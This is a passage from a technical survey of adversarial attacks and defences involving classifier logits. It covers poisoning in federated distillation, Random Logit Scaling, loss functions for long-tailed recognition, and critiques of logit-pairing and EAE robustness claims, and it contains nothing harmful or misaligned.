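Several attacks on federated distillation appeared in 2024. Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024), in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, argued that earlier attacks were inefficient because they targeted model weights, and proposed one that shuffles the entries of the logit vectors. *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024) presented a method for making the trained model give wrong answers with high confidence. *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024) reported that a refined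 version reduced accuracy further.

*On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) compares false predictions with false weights. In federated averaging, clients send their models' weights to a server, which averages them. A single malicious client that knows the other clients' weights can make the average equal any chosen weights w̃ by sending N·w̃ minus the sum of the other clients' weights, where N is the total number of clients.

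A client who sends predictions has less control, because two probability vectors are never more than √2 apart. Roux and colleagues show that if a fraction α of the clients lie, the gradient of the server's loss changes by at most √2·C·α, where C depends on the server's weights and the images but not on the predictions. If 10% of the clients lie, the limit is about 0.14C. Since C can be large, this bound alone doesn't guarantee that the harm is small.

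The experiment used 20 clients and CINIC-10, an image collection with ten classes. Federated averaging collapsed when 10% of the clients sent random noise instead of weights. Distillation lost only a little accuracy when 45% of the clients replaced their prediction for each image with a random label that they all shared. Both attacks were deliberately naive, and all the clients had similar data, which makes false answers easier to outvote.

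Roux and colleagues then designed two attacks, LMA and CPA, and found that both disrupted distillation more than earlier attacks did. Dhasade and colleagues later borrowed these attacks. As a defence, Roux and colleagues proposed ExpGuard, which tracks each client's behaviour over successive rounds. Dhasade and colleagues point out that ExpGuard doesn't suit their own setting, where different clients may lie on each query.

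A server can restrict dishonest clients further by accepting only the name of each client's top class. *TallyTrain* (Achanta and Reed, 2026) uses such votes mainly to reduce communication. With 100 classes, a client sends one byte per image instead of 400. On CIFAR-100, training on votes raised accuracy by 1.35 percentage points compared with training on averaged probabilities. Achanta and Reed attribute this to under-trained clients, which are often confidently wrong and distort the average.

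The same arithmetic applies when a client lies. Suppose two honest clients report 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and a liar reports 1 for "dog". The average is 0.4 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog", so "dog" wins. If each client has one vote instead, "cat" wins by two to one, because claiming more confidence no longer gives the liar more influence. A few liars can still decide the vote when the honest clients disagree.

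### Messages between a device and the cloud

When a device sends its data to a remote server that runs the model, an attacker on the connection can alter the logits only if the messages contain them. In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) built a small robot car that sends camera pictures to a server. The server detects objects and returns speed and steering commands, so the class scores never travel over the connection.

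Their experiments changed the pictures with FGSM and PGD and, separately, delayed or dropped messages. At the largest budget, PGD reduced the share of objects the server detected from 0.68 to 0.15. With a delay of 150 milliseconds and no change to any picture or score, the car failed to stop at any of three stop signs. Someone who could rewrite the messages would have little reason to target logits, since forged steering commands would control the car directly.

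If a system sent logits over a connection, digital signatures would let the receiver detect changes made in transit. Signatures would not stop a dishonest client in federated inference, because that client could sign its own false logits.

### A defender who changes the logits

A model's operator can also alter its logits to mislead an attacker. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) uses this defense against score-based attacks, which are black-box attacks on the input that use the scores a service returns. The attacker submits slightly different pictures and checks whether the correct class's lead shrinks.

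Random Logit Scaling (RLS) multiplies all the logits by a new positive random number m for each query. This never changes the predicted class. For the cat picture, the probability of "cat" without scaling is 0.876. With m = 0.5, the logits become (2.5, 1.5, 0) and the probability falls to about 0.69. With m = 3, they become (15, 9, 0) and it rises to about 0.998. An attacker who submits a slightly altered picture can't easily tell whether a change in the score comes from the picture or from m. An earlier defence, adding random noise to the logits, also confuses attackers, but it can reduce accuracy by changing which logit is largest.

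Dashtbani and colleagues allowed each attacker 10,000 queries. The next table gives the success rates of five attacks, with an L∞ budget of 0.05, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The third column gives each attack's lowest success rate against three other randomised defences.

| Attack | No defence | Best other randomised defence | RLS, m from 0.5 to 10 | RLS, m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
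| NES | 99.5% | 84.9% | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| Bandit | 100% | 46.6% | 25.7% | 1.6% |
| Square | 100% | 66.2% | 59.9% | 43.1% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 43.1% | 18.8% | 17.9% |
| ZO-signSGD | 94.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 65.4% |

A sixth attack, BruSLe, changes only a few pixels. With ten pixels, its success rate fell from 99.1% to 54.1% under the wider range of m. RLS was much less effective against larger changes. The Square attack, which tries random square-shaped changes, still succeeded on 85% to 94% of images when the L∞ budget doubled to 0.1.

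The defence makes the reported probabilities less useful to honest users. Expected calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence differs from its actual accuracy, and the wider range of m raised it from 0.027 to 0.045. The higher figure almost equals the network's error rate of 4.47%, as one would expect if the service reported a confidence of 1 for nearly every picture. When m ranges uniformly up to 1,000, only about one value in a hundred is below 10, so most answers contain little information beyond the predicted class.

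Attackers who know about a defence can adapt to it. Dashtbani and colleagues showed this with AAA, an earlier defence that alters logits so that the attacker's loss follows a wave-like curve. They modified the Square attack to reverse direction whenever it stopped making progress, which raised its success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%.

RLS was also tested against attackers who submit each picture k times and average the results, which reduces the effect of the random factor. Depending on the range of m, the Square attack succeeded on 36% to 40% of images with k = 1 and 43% to 55% with k = 10. In separate runs on fewer images, it succeeded on 62% to 76% with k = 25 and 72% to 74% with k = 100. The attack succeeded more often against the other randomised defences at every k, with a rate of about 84% at k = 100. Averaging therefore removes much of the protection, but each step of the attack takes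 k queries.

Their tests don't cover a different adaptation that might not need repeated queries. In the threat model, the service returns the scaled logits, and an attacker could use them to compute the difference of logits ratio, which m doesn't affect. If the service returns probabilities instead, the attacker could compute the same ratio from the differences between their logarithms, unless rounding has turned the smaller probabilities into zeros. The reported success rates may therefore overstate how well RLS would withstand such an attack.

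RLS also leaves the network's decision boundaries unchanged, so every adversarial picture that fooled the original network still fools the defended one. An attacker can look for such pictures using only the predicted labels, or try a transfer attack. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that RLS offers little protection against label-only attacks, though they note that these attacks need many more queries.

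## Is training on perturbed logits the same as changing the loss function?

Training on perturbed logits reduces ℓ(z + Δ, y), where ℓ is the cross-entropy and y the correct class. If a rule computes Δ from the logits and the label alone, then z and y determine this value completely. The rule therefore defines a new loss on the original logits:

ℓ′(z, y) = ℓ(z + Δ(z, y), y)

Training with ℓ′ instead of the cross-entropy, without the perturbation step, gives the same network. An attack on the input can't be replaced by a new function of the logits at x, because the loss at x + δ depends on the logits of a different picture, and two networks that agree on x can disagree on x + δ.

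Training on perturbed logits is equivalent to changing the loss function, because the loss affects the weights only through its gradient with respect to the logits. For a CIFAR-10 image, perturbing the logits changes this gradient, a vector of ten numbers, and the rest of the backward pass works as usual. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) uses this equivalence to train a two-class classifier whose output probabilities will later be perturbed. It replaces each log-probability in the cross-entropy with its average over the perturbation and adds a term that keeps the two classes' logits apart.

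### The loss behind the half-gap shift

Qian and colleagues don't derive the loss that their rule produces, so the results here are calculated from their formulas. If the program treats Δ as a constant when it differentiates, the gradient on the logits is still the vector of probabilities with 1 subtracted for the correct class, but the probabilities are computed at z + Δ. For the cat picture, with logits (5, 3, 0) for "cat", "dog" and "truck", the perturbation changes the gradient from (−0.124, 0.118, 0.006) to (−0.505, 0.495, 0.009). Training moves the logits against the gradient, so it raises "cat" and lowers "dog" with or without the perturbation, but the perturbed gradient is about four times as large on those two logits.

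With only two classes, the gap d determines everything. Ordinary training pushes the correct logit up with strength 1/(1 + eᵈ), which shrinks as the gap grows. The perturbed logits are always tied below the threshold γ, so the strength there is always 0.5:

| Gap d | Ordinary push | Push with the shift, γ = 3.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.5 |
| 3.6 | 0.027 | 0.5 |
| 3.63 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
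| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Below the threshold, a loss with these slopes is (γ − d)/2 plus a constant, and above it the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy. This closely resembles the hinge loss, max(0, γ − d), which support vector machines use to widen each example's gap until it reaches a set margin. Training with the half-gap shift likewise keeps widening the gap until it reaches 3.63, then almost stops.

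The shift strengthens the push most for images that the network already classifies correctly with a probability of about 0.97, rather than for those nearest the boundary. Compared with ordinary training, it multiplies the push by (1 + eᵈ)/2, which is 1 for a tie, 4.2 for a gap of 2 and about 19 just below the threshold. For a misclassified image with d = −2, Algorithm 1 weakens the push from 0.88 to 0.5.

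A margin of 3.63 means little without the scale of the logits, since a network can widen every gap between logits by scaling up the weights of its last layer. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) makes a related point about classifiers whose logits are the cosine of the angle between features and weights, multiplied by a scale factor. If the factor is 30, a margin of 3.63 in the logits is a margin of 0.121 in the cosine. Confusing the two units makes the training gradient very different from the intended one.

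### What happens if the gradient passes through Δ

The shift depends on the logits, so a program can also differentiate through it. Below the threshold, the perturbed logits of "cat" and "dog" both equal the average of the two originals, so a small increase in either original raises both perturbed logits by half as much. For the cat picture, the gradient becomes (−0.005, −0.005, 0.009). Training would then lower "truck" and raise "cat" and "dog" equally, which would not separate the top two classes. With only two classes, the loss is ln 2 for any gap below the threshold, so the gradient is exactly zero.

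The two gradients differ by (−0.5, +0.5, 0), which is the gradient of −d/2. This holds for any number of classes. Below the threshold, holding Δ constant gives the same gradient as differentiating through it and subtracting half the gap from the loss. The hinge-like push therefore comes entirely from holding Δ constant. The loss would be the same in both cases, 0.70 for the cat picture, so it would be impossible to tell from the loss alone which gradient the program used.

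Algorithm 1 does not specify the choice, and the paper does not link to code that would settle it. Qian and colleagues used PyTorch, which differentiates through such dependencies unless the programmer turns this off, so implementing the published steps directly would lose the signal.

Their results nevertheless suggest that they held Δ constant. They raised γ on CIFAR-10 until the rule shifted most images, yet accuracy on unaltered images varied by only about 5.9% across the thresholds. If the gradient had passed through Δ, few images would have trained the network to rank the correct class above its closest rival, and accuracy should have fallen much more. This assumes the networks started from random weights, because a network that could already classify the images might keep most of its accuracy without that training.

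### Three older losses written as logit perturbations

Other researchers have changed logits during training to improve accuracy on ordinary images, often for "long-tailed" data, in which a few classes have most of the images and many classes have only a few each. In *Class-Level Logit Perturbation* (2022), Li, Su and colleagues showed that several existing losses have the form ℓ(z + Δ, y). They had introduced the idea in a shorter conference paper, *Logit Perturbation* (2022).

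The next table gives three of these losses and the half-gap shift. In the formulas, π_j is class j's share of the training images, n_y is the number of images in the correct class, w_j is class j's row of the last layer's weight matrix W, and Σ_y is the covariance matrix of the features in class y. The researcher chooses the constants C and λ.

| Method | Change to the correct logit | Change to another logit j | Effect on the loss |
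|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gap shift | −d/2 | +d/2 for the runner-up, otherwise 0 | Rises for correctly classified images below γ |
| Logit adjustment | λ ln π_y | λ ln π_j | Falls for the most common class, rises for the rarest |
| LDAM | −C/n_y^(1/4) | 0 | Rises for every class, most for rare ones |
| Implicit semantic data augmentation | 0 | (λ/2)(w_j − w_y)ᵀΣ_y(w_j − w_y) | Rises for every class |

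Menon and colleagues proposed logit adjustment in 2021. If 90% of the training pictures show cats, 9% dogs and 1% trucks, the method with λ = 1 adds (−0.105, −2.408, −4.605) to the logits of every picture. For the cat picture, the loss falls from 0.13 to 0.014. For a truck picture with logits (0, 3, 5), the loss rises from 0.13 to 1.04, because the adjusted logit for "dog" is slightly higher than the one for "truck". To reduce this loss, the network must learn to raise the truck logit much further above the others on truck pictures.

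*BAPE* (2025) describes this adjustment as a Bayesian method that ensures the optimal decision rule. A classifier fitted to the training data gives class j a probability proportional to π_j, the class's share of that data, times how well the picture fits the class. During training, the added ln π_j accounts for the share, so z only has to represent the fit. Dropping Δ after training leaves a classifier suited to data in which all classes are equally common. A user can also train the classifier in the ordinary way and then subtract λ ln π_j from each logit.

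Label-distribution-aware margin loss (LDAM), introduced by Cao and colleagues in 2019, lowers only the correct logit, by a margin that is smaller for classes with more images. *Solving the long-tailed distribution problem by exploiting the synergies and balance* (2025) gives the formula with image counts, as in the table, while Li, Su and colleagues use class shares. The two forms differ only by a factor that C can absorb. If one class has 100 times as many images as another, its margin is 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2 times smaller. Suppose the rarer class has a margin of 1 and the more common class has a margin of 0.32. For an image with logits (5, 3, 0), where the first is correct, the margin of 1 changes the logits to (4, 3, 0) and raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.33, while the margin of 0.32 raises it only to 0.18.

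Implicit semantic data augmentation (ISDA), also from 2019, imitates training on infinitely many variants of each image's feature vector h. The variants follow a normal distribution around h with covariance λΣ_y. Moving from h to a variant changes the difference z_j − z_y by a normally distributed amount with variance

v_j = λ(w_j − w_y)ᵀΣ_y(w_j − w_y)

The exponential of this change averages exp(v_j/2). Because the logarithm is concave, the average loss over all variants is at most the ordinary loss with v_j/2 added to each wrong class's logit. ISDA minimises this upper bound, so it doesn't need to generate any variants. If v is 1 for "dog" and 2 for "truck", the cat picture's logits become (5, 3.5, 1) and its loss rises to 0.22.

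For logit adjustment and LDAM, Δ doesn't depend on the logits, so it doesn't matter whether we differentiate through it. ISDA's Δ depends on the last layer's weights W, so its loss depends on W as well as z and y. Unlike the half-gap shift, ISDA derives its Δ from changes to the features, though there may be no input image that produces the changed features.

### Raising the loss to favour a class

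From these examples, Li, Su and colleagues conjectured that perturbing the logits to raise a class's loss, which they call positive augmentation, should improve the network's relative performance on that class, as extra training images of that class would. Lowering the loss, which they call negative augmentation, should have the opposite effect. In the journal version, accepted in April 2023, they rename the two kinds "regular" and "irregular" augmentation.

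With cross-entropy loss and a constant Δ, the push on the correct logit is 1 minus the correct class's probability, or 1 − e^(−loss), so a higher loss always means a stronger push. Logit adjustment raises the push from 0.12 to 0.65 for the truck picture and lowers it from 0.12 to 0.013 for the cat picture.

The conjectures fail without that condition. For example, adding 10 to the loss of every truck picture leaves the gradient and the training unchanged. Differentiating through the half-gap shift is a less obvious example. It raises the cat picture's loss from 0.13 to 0.70 but removes the signal that separates "cat" from "dog".

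*Long-Tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (Li et al., 2022) adds normally distributed noise to the logits, with larger noise for rare classes. The aim is to reduce "softmax saturation", in which the correct class's logit is so far above the others that almost no gradient remains.

As evidence for the conjectures, Li, Su and colleagues measured how each method changed the loss of each class. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, logit adjustment lowered the loss for common classes and raised it for rare ones. LDAM raised the loss for every class, and more so for rare classes. The measurements confirm that the methods change the losses as their designers intended, but they don't show that these changes caused any gain in accuracy.

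Their theoretical model addresses cause and effect more directly. It has two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with opposite centres, and one class is Γ times as common as the other. A linear classifier adds up the input values and a constant. Training chooses the constant that minimises the error after the most harmful permitted shift of each class's score.

The paper's example has two input values, centres at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), a standard deviation of 1, Γ = 2 and a permitted shift of 0.2 for the common class. If we put these values into the paper's formula, increasing the rare class's permitted shift from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers its error from 12.7% to 10.6% and raises the common class's error from 4.6% to 5.7%. The overall error stays at about 7.3%. The larger shift moves the boundary between the classes but doesn't change how the classifier weights the inputs.

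A class can be hard to classify for reasons other than rarity. In another version of the model, the common class has more widely spread inputs and a higher error than the rare one. Allowing larger harmful shifts for the common class then reduces its error but raises the rare class's error. A method that always favours the rarest class would favour the wrong class here.

### Learning the perturbation with PGD on the logits

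Li, Su and colleagues then used optimisation to choose Δ, in a method they call learning to perturb logits (LPL). For each class, LPL computes one vector Δ_c and adds it to the logits of all that class's images in the current batch. It chooses Δ_c to maximise the loss for classes that need help and minimise it for the rest.

On balanced data, a class needs help if the network's average probability for the correct answer is below the mean over all classes. On long-tailed data, the rarer classes need help, and the researcher chooses the cutoff between rarer and more common classes. The maximum size of Δ_c can be the same for every class or larger for classes further from the mean or cutoff.

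Their search resembles PGD. For a class that needs help, each step is

Δ_c ← Δ_c + α · average of (softmax(z) − e_c)

where the average covers the class's images in the batch, e_c is a vector with 1 for class c and 0 elsewhere, and α is the step size. The algorithm updates the logits and repeats. For the other classes it subtracts the step. Unlike PGD on the input, this search needs no extra passes through the network, only softmax calculations on logits that the network has already computed. The number of steps is the permitted size divided by α, rounded down, and replaces PGD's projection.

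The resulting changes can be very small. With a permitted size of 0.4 and α = 0.02, both among the settings tried on balanced data, LPL takes 20 steps and would change the cat picture's logits from (5, 3, 0) to about (4.95, 3.05, 0) if it were the only cat in its batch. The half-gap shift would change them to (4, 4, 0). The permitted sizes for long-tailed data were larger, up to 5. LPL is equivalent to a new loss on the batch's logits rather than on each image's logits separately, because Δ_c depends on all of a class's images in the batch.

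On the ordinary CIFAR-10 data, LPL reduced a ResNet-110's test error from 6.76% to 5.72%, compared with 5.98% for ISDA with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. On CIFAR-100, LPL reduced a ResNet-110's error from 28.67% to 25.87%, compared with 26.35% for ISDA with dropout. The gains were smaller for a Wide-ResNet-28-10, where LPL reduced the CIFAR-100 error from 18.53% to 17.61%.

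The next table shows test errors after training on long-tailed data. The ratios compare the numbers of images in the largest and smallest classes. iNaturalist 2018 has 435,713 training photographs in 8,142 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 100:1 | CIFAR-100, 100:1 | CIFAR-100, 10:1 | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISDA with dropout | 26.45% | 62.60% | 44.49% | 39.92% |
| LDAM | 26.45% | 59.40% | 42.71% | 34.13% |
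| Logit adjustment | 22.33% | 56.11% | 41.66% | 31.56% |
| LPL, same limit for every class | 23.97% | 58.03% | 41.86% | 32.06% |
| LPL, varying limits | 22.05% | 55.75% | 39.03% | 30.59% |

ISDA's poor results fit the view that raising every class's loss does little for rare classes. LPL with varying limits has the lowest error in every column, but its advantage over logit adjustment is below one percentage point in three of them. With the same limit for every class, LPL is worse than logit adjustment in every column. LPL's search therefore improves on logit adjustment's simple formula only if the limits also favour the right classes. Combining the two methods gave lower errors than either alone, 21.46% on CIFAR-10 and 53.89% on CIFAR-100 at a class imbalance ratio of 100:1.

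These are all error rates on unaltered test images. Li, Su and colleagues describe the maximisation as "category-level adversarial learning on the logits", but they did not attack the trained networks. Their results show that perturbing logits can improve ordinary accuracy, but not whether it improves resistance to FGSM or PGD.

### Work since 2023

Later methods choose a separate Δ for each image. *Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning* (Zhou, Wu and Ng, 2023) addresses spurious correlations. For example, a network may learn to recognise dogs by the grass around them and then mistake a dog in water for a drake. The method simulates moving an image's features toward classes the network might confuse it with, and uses these movements to derive a term for each logit. The loss reduces to logit adjustment when some of its settings are zero, and to ISDA when some are zero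 and the classes are balanced. "Robust" in the title refers mainly to robustness to such misleading cues, not to adversarial perturbations.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) trains a second network to produce the perturbations. This network receives ten measurements for each image, including its loss, its margin, the size of the gradient on its logits, and its class's average loss. The half-gap shift uses only the gap, so it treats two images with the same gap alike even if one belongs to a class the classifier rarely gets right.

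*Gradient Perturbation* (2026) leaves the logits unchanged and adds a learned vector δ_c to the logit gradient of every image in class c. Backpropagation carries the change to the weights. δ_c has one number per class, whereas perturbing the weight gradient directly would take one number per weight. If δ_c stays fixed, the method is equivalent to adding the weighted sum δ_c·z to the loss. The half-gap shift with a constant Δ also adds a vector to the logit gradient, (−0.380, 0.377, 0.003) for the cat picture, but this vector varies from image to image. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (Li, 2026) extends LPL to hidden layers.

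The older formulas are still used for long-tailed data. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) compares their recall, the share of a class's images that the network identifies correctly, on a ResNet-152. Its own method, GBS, is a version of logit adjustment for finite data.

| Method | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 38.52% | 18.28% | 3.51% | 22.67% |
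| LDAM | 36.37% | 16.06% | 5.08% | 21.22% |
| Logit adjustment after training | 36.11% | 28.53% | 17.86% | 29.18% |
| GBS | 34.23% | 29.37% | 24.20% | 30.11% |

Logit adjustment raised recall on rare classes fivefold and lowered it by 2.4 points on common ones. LDAM helped rare classes only slightly, and recall on medium classes fell even though LDAM raises their loss too. Raising a class's loss therefore doesn't guarantee better results for that class when the losses of other classes also rise.

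Recall alone can make logit adjustment look better than it is, because a network can identify more trucks by predicting "truck" more often. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) also measures precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct, for models that analyse individual biological cells. Averaged over nine settings, LDAM raised rare-class recall by 0.040 and precision by 0.026 compared with cross-entropy. Logit adjustment improved recall by a similar amount but had the lowest precision of the six losses tested. The paper attributes logit adjustment's gains mainly to a shifted decision threshold, and found little improvement in how well the features separate the classes.

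## Does training on perturbed logits protect against input attacks?

Training on perturbed logits uses no altered images, so any resistance to them must come from how the changed loss shapes the weights. Qian and colleagues report that their training on endogenous adversarial examples (EAEs) produces such resistance, but they tested it only with transfer attacks. Stronger white-box attacks have defeated several similar methods that also looked robust at first.

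### The experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Qian and colleagues compared EAE training with three kinds of adversarial training on the input, using the same network design for all four methods on each data set:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
| Passes through the data | 4 | 15 |
| EAE training | γ = 3.63 | γ = 2.0 |
| FGSM training | ε = 16/255 | ε = 0.01 |
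| "Fast" training | ε = 16/255, one step of 20/255 | ε = 0.01, one step of 3/255 |
| PGD training | ε = 16/255, 7 steps of 8/255 | ε = 0.01, 4 steps of 1/255 |

For each data set they also trained a ResNet-18 on unaltered images in the ordinary way, as a benchmark.

They made the attacked test images by running FGSM, PGD and related attacks on two other networks, a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet. They then gave these images to the trained networks. The test on clean images used only pictures that that VGG-16 or ResNet-18 classified correctly, which makes it easier than a test on all images.

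On clean images, the EAE network was 7.21 to 14.68 percentage points more accurate than the three rivals on CIFAR-10, and 8.31 to 11.47 points more accurate on ImageNet. It was less accurate than the ordinary benchmark on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Qian and colleagues attribute the advantage over the rivals to EAE's smaller shift, which disturbs the decision boundary less than training on PGD images does.

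On attacked CIFAR-10 images, the EAE network was 11 to 39 points more accurate than the ordinary network. But it was 2 to 15 points less accurate than the other three methods, and the gap widened as the attack budget grew because their accuracy hardly changed. On attacked ImageNet images, the EAE network was about 7 to 10 points more accurate than the other three methods, which all did worse than the ordinary network. PGD training was the least accurate.

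### Weaknesses in the evidence

The main weakness is the lack of a white-box attack. A transferred image exploits the errors of the network it was made for, and another network may not share them. Surviving a transferred attack is therefore weak evidence that a network would resist an attacker who can compute its gradients. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) trained a network for handwritten digits with a penalty on large logits. It correctly classified 24.52% of images from a transferred PGD attack, but 0.00% of images from a white-box PGD attack. The 11 to 39 points that EAE training gained over ordinary training could also disappear under a white-box attack.

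The ImageNet result looks even weaker when we account for accuracy on clean images. The EAE-trained network led its rivals by 8.31 to 11.47 points on clean images and by 7 to 10 points on attacked ones. Its lead would have stayed the same if the attacks had reduced every network's accuracy equally, so these figures give no sign that it lost less accuracy than its rivals did. On CIFAR-10 it clearly lost more. Wherever it trailed a rival by 2 points or more under attack, it had led that rival by at least 7.21 points on clean images, so it lost at least 9 points more than that rival.

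The ImageNet benchmark has another problem. It is an ordinary ResNet-18, while the networks compared with it are AlexNets, an older and generally less accurate design. When a PGD-trained AlexNet does worse than the ResNet-18, the cause may be the training, the design or both. A comparison with an ordinary AlexNet trained on the same schedule would have separated these explanations. The lack of that comparison also undermines the claim that EAE training doesn't reduce clean accuracy on ImageNet.

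On CIFAR-10, the competing methods were trained with a budget of 16/255, twice the 8/255 that is now usual, and large budgets can reduce accuracy on clean images. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found that a small ResNet trained with PGD at 16/255 had a clean accuracy of 65.7%, compared with 83.0% after ordinary training. EAE training's lead on clean images may therefore come partly from the budget chosen for the competing methods.

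Qian and colleagues also varied the threshold γ, and the results are evidence against their explanation. Raising γ makes the algorithm shift the logits of more images. If the shifts protected the network, more of them should protect it better. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked images rose by at most 1.6 points over the whole range of thresholds. On ImageNet, it rose by only 2 points when γ increased tenfold, from 1.86 to 19.17. Qian and colleagues take this as a reason to choose a small γ, since a larger one lengthens training and lowers clean accuracy. But they don't report a run with γ = 0, where the algorithm never shifts any logits and becomes ordinary training on the same schedule, so it's unclear how accurate the network would be without the shifts.

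### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Three years earlier, a different group had made a stronger claim for training that acts on the logits. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, left the logits unchanged but added a penalty to the loss. They proposed three versions:

- Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) penalises the squared distance between the logits of a clean image and those of its attacked version. If the cat picture has logits (5, 3, 0) and PGD changes them to (3, 4, 1), the squared distance is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.
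- Clean logit pairing penalises the distance between the logits of two clean images chosen at random, which usually belong to different classes.
- Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logit vector itself, which for (5, 3, 0) is √34, or about 5.8.

ALP needs an attack on every training image, so it saves no time compared with PGD training. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing need no attack and add almost no computation, so they are the methods most similar to EAE training. Kannan and colleagues included clean logit pairing only as a control, and were surprised that it appeared to give high robustness on handwritten digits and house numbers. Their best results with it also relied on adding random Gaussian noise to the training images.

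The main result was on the full ImageNet dataset. Under white-box attacks with a budget of 16/255, ALP classified 27.9% of images correctly, compared with 3.9% for mixed clean and PGD training and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. The attacks were targeted and took at most 10 steps.

A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ALP network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 lowered its accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the network predict the attacker's chosen class on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. At this budget an ordinary network's accuracy is also roughly zero, so ALP had made the attack slower but no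 less successful. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published ALP figures came from other, unreleased networks, so the refutation strictly applies only to the released one.

Engstrom and colleagues also noted that ALP departs from the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues in two ways. It keeps a loss term for clean images, and it trains on attacks that push the network towards a particular wrong class instead of raising the loss as far as possible. A defence that resists only these targeted attacks is weaker than one that resists attacks meant to cause any error.

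Mosbach and colleagues then tested all three versions. Nobody had released networks trained with clean logit pairing or logit squeezing, so they trained their own, with Gaussian noise as in the original paper. They compared PGD at its default settings with a much stronger attack. On handwritten digits (MNIST), the default was 40 small steps from one starting point, and the strong attack took 200 larger steps from each of 10,000 random starting points. On CIFAR-10, the default was 10 steps from one starting point, and the strong attack took 400 steps from each of 100. The budget was 76.5/255 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images.

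| Training | Attacked images in training? | MNIST, default | MNIST, strong | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | No | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | No | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| ALP added to ordinary training | In the penalty only | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| PGD training | Yes | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |

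Logit squeezing scores much higher than PGD training under the default attack on CIFAR-10 (27.0% against 16.0%), but lower under the strong attack. The two methods that use no attacked images lose nearly all their apparent robustness on both data sets, while the two that use them keep most of it on MNIST and some on CIFAR-10.

ALP does slightly better than PGD training here, although Mosbach and colleagues caution that it may still only be making adversarial examples harder to find, not making the network more robust. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the strong attack lowered the accuracy of another network released by Kannan and colleagues from 31.8% to 3.6%. Adding ALP to full adversarial training on this dataset raised accuracy under attack only from 16.3% to 16.5%, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 percentage points.

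### How a defence can hide its gradients

When an attack fails, either the budget contains no adversarial example or the attack missed one. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore only an upper limit on the network's accuracy under the best possible attack. A default PGD run that leaves 70.6% of digits correct shows that at least 29.4% have an adversarial example, but some of the rest may have one too.

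PGD follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so it relies on the loss rising fairly steadily toward the errors. A defence can disturb this rise without removing the errors. The loss may become nearly flat around the image, as happened with defensive distillation, or develop many small peaks where the search gets stuck. Researchers call such gradients masked or obfuscated. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that this effect explained the apparent success of several published defences. According to Kannan and colleagues, the training method of Mądry and colleagues was the only one of its kind that Athalye's group tried and failed to break.

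Mosbach and colleagues consider logit pairing a case of this problem. Their plots of the loss around individual images showed many local peaks for the networks trained with logit penalties. They also ran PGD on single digits from 10,000 random starting points and recorded the highest loss each run reached. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10 (about 2.3) guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have a higher one. For some digits, only a few starting points led to such a loss, so an evaluation with a single starting point would usually have counted those digits as safe.

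Whether EAE training hides gradients is unknown. Transfer attacks can't reveal it, because they use another network's gradients.

### The logit gap and the input gradient

Shafahi and colleagues asked why adversarial training works and whether a cheaper method could imitate it. They started from the L∞ version of the linear distance estimate, which divides the lead of the correct class y over class j by the L1 norm of that lead's gradient:

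ε ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_j‖₁

For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the formula predicted that 54.97% of images would survive attacks with a budget of 8/255, and 56.22% did. The formula was much less accurate for an adversarially trained digit network, predicting 56.73% when 95.25% survived, probably because the linear approximation is less accurate at the larger budget.

This ratio rises when the logit gap grows or the gradient difference shrinks. Adversarial training shrinks both, but it raises the ratio because it shrinks the gradient difference far more. Shafahi and colleagues then tried shrinking the gap directly, hoping that the gradients would shrink with it.

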